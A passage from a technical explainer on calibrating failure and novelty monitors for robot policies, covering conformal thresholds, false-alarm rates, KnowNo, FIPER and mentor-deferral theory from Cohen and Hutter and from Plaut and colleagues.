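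Some of that gain may come from avoiding repeats. The procedure could request the same demonstration more than once, so the 75 random requests yielded only 46 new ones on average, compared with 69 for VFD and 75 for the heads. A head's variance drops to its minimum at an observation as soon as the matching demonstration enters its stored set, so the next request is for a different demonstration.

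The saving in computation is clearer. The whole procedure took about 15 GPU-minutes with the backbone head and about 15 GPU-hours with VFD, mostly to train the second policy. The decoder head was better at referral but took about a second to score each situation, ten times as long as the backbone head.

In *interactive imitation learning*, an expert gives feedback on situations that the learner itself has reached, and some methods use uncertainty or risk to decide when to query the expert. Keller and colleagues cite EnsembleDAgger, which uses an ensemble, and ThriftyDAgger, which combines novelty with risk and accounts for a budget for help. Adding risk addresses the narrow slot in the first example, which is familiar but difficult. A single-policy head could replace an ensemble's novelty score with much less computation, but it would have to detect novelty during an attempt. Keller and colleagues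 found that their heads responded to sudden changes during execution, with an average AUROC of about 0.80, but they didn't test whether the response came early enough for a helper to act on it.

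## How should the threshold for stopping or asking be set?

A gate checks its score at every step, so a small false-alarm rate per step can become a large one per episode. Suppose the score exceeds the threshold on 1% of familiar steps and an episode lasts 500 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. To keep the probability per episode at 5%, the rate per step has to be about 0.01%, or one step in 10,000.

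Steps are rarely independent, because consecutive camera images hardly differ. If the score stays constant for blocks of 50 steps, an episode has ten independent chances of an alarm, and the 1% rate gives a false alarm in 9.6% of episodes. If the score never changes within an episode, 1% of episodes have a false alarm. The average number of alarming steps per episode is five in all three cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer episodes.

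A rate of 0.01% per step keeps the episode rate at or below 5% however the steps are correlated, because the probability of at least one alarm can't exceed the sum of the per-step probabilities. With blocks of 50 steps, though, the episode rate would be only 0.1%, so the threshold would be much higher than necessary and real alarms would come later.

### Calibrating on whole episodes

*Conformal prediction* avoids having to model the correlation by treating a whole episode as one observation. For a novelty score, it works as follows:

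1. Hold out n familiar, successful episodes that played no part in fitting the score.
2. Record the maximum score in each.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate α and set the threshold to the k-th smallest maximum, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. Suppose a new familiar episode is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 episodes are equally likely. Its maximum is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. According to *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which uses this rule for a robot monitor, the true rate is below α by less than 1/(n + 1). A 5% rate needs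 at least 19 held-out episodes and a 1% rate needs at least 99, because k would be larger than n with fewer episodes.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few episodes. With 20 episodes and α = 10%, the ordinary 90% quantile is the 18th smallest maximum, which a new episode exceeds with probability 3/21, or 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile and so treats its error level as approximate.

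*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that even the corrected bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 episodes and α = 5%, about one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%. A designer who calibrates only once could run the robot for years with one of those thresholds.

### What the bound leaves out

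Calibrating on successful episodes limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that ignored the camera and produced random numbers would satisfy the same bound by raising an alarm in 5% of successful episodes, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states this limitation for its own monitor, STAC, and adds that there is also no bound on false alarms in unfamiliar episodes that succeed, such as wiping up a spill with a green towel. Either guarantee would require failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar situations.

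The bound also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. If one episode in a hundred fails and the monitor catches 80% of failures, 10,000 episodes produce 80 correct alarms and up to 495 false ones. In the worst case, about six alarms in seven are false, and an operator may stop responding to alarms.

The false-alarm rate therefore has to be read together with the detection rate and the time of the first alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports all three and notes that a monitor can have a very early detection time simply because it raises an alarm immediately in every episode. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* counts a failure as detected early only if the first alarm comes no later than the failure.

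A designer who has recorded failures can calibrate the threshold on them instead. Given 19 failed episodes, the designer finds the highest score in each before the last moment at which a stop would have helped, then sets the threshold just below the smallest of these 19 values. A new failure exchangeable with the recorded ones then has at most a 5% chance of going undetected in time. This method doesn't bound the false-alarm rate, and its guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of failure, which are the main reason for using a novelty score.

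*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that combines two scores. One comes from random network distillation on the policy's own features, and the other measures how widely the policy's sampled actions are spread. FIPER sums each score over a short window and calibrates a separate time-varying threshold for each on a few successful runs. It predicts a failure only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

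FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores do, so if each score has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the combination does too. But if the scores detect 90% and 80% of failures on their own, the combination detects only between 70% and 80%. If a policy confidently treats a full mug as an empty one, at most the first score would raise an alarm, so FIPER would not. Römer and colleagues report more accurate and earlier predictions than existing methods in five simulated and real environments, so requiring both alarms seems to work well for the failures they tested.

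### When the episodes stop being exchangeable

Exchangeability fails when conditions change after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists environmental conditions, operator behaviour, worn hardware and sensor drift as causes. Suppose the maximum scores of familiar episodes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and haze on the camera lens raises every score by 0.5. A threshold set for 5% false alarms would then produce 26%. If a change instead lowered every score by 0.5, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.4%, but more dangerous situations would go undetected because their scores would drop too.

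The gate can also change which states the robot visits. During calibration, the policy runs without interruption. If the gate has no influence before it fires, a gated robot behaves the same way until the first alarm, so the bound on the chance of at least one false alarm still holds. That is enough for an aircraft that brakes to a stop and stays there. A robot that resumes after an alarm starts from wherever the fallback controller left it. No calibration episode contains such a restart, so the bound doesn't cover later alarms.

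Recalibrating on the robot's own data can increase false alarms. If the designer resets the threshold every month using only the episodes that ended without an alarm, each new threshold will be lower, because the highest score in every one of those episodes was below the old threshold. Each reset cuts off another 5% of the remaining episodes. After ten rounds, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original familiar episodes would pass, and the rest would trigger false alarms. To avoid this, the designer needs some episodes that run to the end regardless of the score, perhaps with a person watching.

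### Calibrating a robot's questions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its method, KnowNo, addresses ambiguous instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model proposes several next steps and assigns a confidence to each. The robot keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

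Ren and colleagues collect 400 scenarios, label the correct option in each and record the model's confidence in it. They then set the threshold low enough that the correct option stays in the set in at least a chosen share of new scenarios. They also correct for unlucky calibration sets, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. For a target of 85%, they calibrate for about 89%.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest confidence assigned to the correct option at any step. If the correct options have confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence's score is 0.4. The calibration sequences assume that all earlier actions were correct. This also holds for the robot as long as every set contains the correct option, because the person picks that option whenever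 the set has more than one. Once a set omits it, the whole sequence counts as a failure, so later steps can't affect the guarantee.

These are the results on real robots. "Simple set" adds options in order of confidence until their total reaches a chosen level, which Ren and colleagues tuned to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation:

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request |
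|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simple set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failed grasps. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of kitchen scenarios but needed help in 86%. Calibration compensates for a poor score by having the robot ask more questions, and nothing limits how many it asks.

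KnowNo bounds how often a robot acts wrongly without asking, which a novelty threshold does not bound. This is possible because people have labelled the right answers in scenarios like those the robot will meet, whereas a novelty score fitted only to familiar data has no such labels.

### Thresholds that adapt

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* calls for adaptive calibration or refitting in long deployments. A simple adaptive rule changes the threshold q after every episode:

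q ← q + η(e − α),

where e is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.2 and α = 5%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.19 and any other episode lowers it by 0.01, so the threshold settles where one episode in twenty gives a false alarm. Adding up the changes over T episodes shows that the average false-alarm rate differs from α by exactly the total change in q divided by ηT. If all scores lie between 0 and 4, that change can't exceed 4.2, so after 1,000 episodes the average is within 2.1 percentage points of 5%. This holds without exchangeability, even if the conditions keep changing.

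Finding e is difficult because nobody knows whether a stopped robot would have failed. If the rule treats every alarm as false, it will raise the threshold until only 5% of episodes trigger an alarm, even when a fogged lens makes 30% of episodes fail. The average also allows a burst of false alarms after a long run without any.

A sequential test can detect that conditions have changed, while leaving the threshold as it is. After each episode, the test computes p, the share of all episodes so far, including the latest, whose maximum score is at least as high as the latest episode's. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) after each episode. As long as the episodes are exchangeable, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An ordinary episode with p = 0.5 shrinks the stake by 29%, while two in a row with p = 0.01 multiply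 it by 25. The test is suited to deciding when to recalibrate, but its result comes too late to help in the episode where the first tyre appears.

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) keep the threshold fixed and adapt the policy instead. They measure how much an ensemble of value networks disagrees on a small dataset from the place where the robot will work. While the disagreement is above the threshold, they widen the range of simulated conditions and continue training. This avoids trials on the real robot, but repeating the check makes it more likely that an unready policy will pass.

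### A mentor and a posterior

Calibration can't guarantee safety in situations unlike the calibration data, so a stronger guarantee needs assumptions about the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that can let a mentor choose its next action. The agent has a posterior distribution over possible models of the world and another over models of the mentor. At each step it does the following:

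1. Take the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected return in the worst of these models, and call that return Y.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model from the posteriors, and calculate the return X of following that mentor in that world.
4. Defer to the mentor if X exceeds Y by more than a positive random amount, or if Y is 0. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

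The difference X − Y is a cautious estimate of the helper's advantage, which a novelty score doesn't measure.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause an event E that has never happened before. The probability that it never does so is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

where w_E is the prior probability of a particular world-model. This model matches the true world until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Because E has never happened, the data fit this model exactly as well as the true one, and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays among those the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case return of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. Nobody has to describe E in advance.

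The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 1 − 10⁻⁸. The theorem also applies equally to harmless and harmful events. The first grip on a patterned tablecloth and the first thrown mug are both unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to the mentor.

The guarantee requires the agent's models to include the true world and the disastrous variant for E. The performance results also require the agent's mentor-models to include the mentor's policy. These results are that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. There is no bound on how long this takes, and computing the posterior is intractable in general.

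Single-model scores do not provide such a posterior. The posterior behind the elliptical score covers only the last layer's weights. If the features are the same for full and empty mugs, no weights can describe a world in which only full mugs spill. The true world then has zero prior probability, and the theorem doesn't apply, however large the score's multiplier is.

### A mentor and a distance

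Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a distance instead of a posterior. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent never observes μ, the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in that round. The aim is that, as T grows, the agent's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the fraction of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

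Their main assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice carries over to similar inputs. If π(x) is the mentor's action for x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Using the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many small sections and choose which action is safe in each one independently, so a question in one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. The mentor would be certain to survive. The agent makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its probability of surviving is roughly 1 in 80,000.

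The mentor's policy must therefore belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is sufficient that the class has a finite VC dimension d, a measure of how many arbitrary patterns of actions it can produce, and that the inputs are never too concentrated in a small region. The algorithm learns which policy in the class matches the mentor, with the help of occasional random questions, and this keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the nearest input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action is further away than a threshold, which keeps the harm from each mistake small.

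In a later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, set the threshold to T^(−1/(n+1)). With one-dimensional inputs, this is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds and 0.001 for a million. A longer deployment needs a stricter threshold because small risks add up. The total extra risk compared with the mentor is then at most of order

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

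where σ is smaller the more concentrated the inputs may be. The number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), leaving out factors for the policy class and the spread of the inputs. They also extend the guarantee to tasks where actions have permanent effects and the agent never gets a fresh start. There, the average shortfall in reward per step goes to zero.

These rates are very slow when inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring constants, after a million rounds they give the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question as 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 512, the number of features in the backbone head from Keller and colleagues. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with an offline dataset could improve the bounds considerably.

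The algorithm doesn't need to know L or the inputs' coordinates, but it must compute exact nearest-neighbour distances in a space where local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. If a network maps a full mug and an empty mug to the same features, the distance between them is zero. But the mentor would carry the full mug more slowly, so advice about one doesn't apply to the other, and no finite L satisfies the local generalization assumption.

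Many scores also measure the wrong quantity, even with good features. Once the data cover all directions, the elliptical score can be low even for a point far from every example. A novelty score computed from the state alone doesn't account for which action the mentor recommended in similar states. If the mentor always gripped the handle in similar situations and the policy now proposes gripping the rim, the novelty score would be low because the state is familiar, but the algorithm would ask. A designer could get closer to the algorithm's behavior by storing feature vectors separately for each recommended action and measuring the distance to the nearest vector stored for the proposed action.

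Spectral normalization with residual connections keeps the constant finite, but the constant can be much larger for the features than for the inputs. In the earlier example with eleven blocks, it can rise from L to 2,048L, and the bound on the extra risk grows by the same factor.
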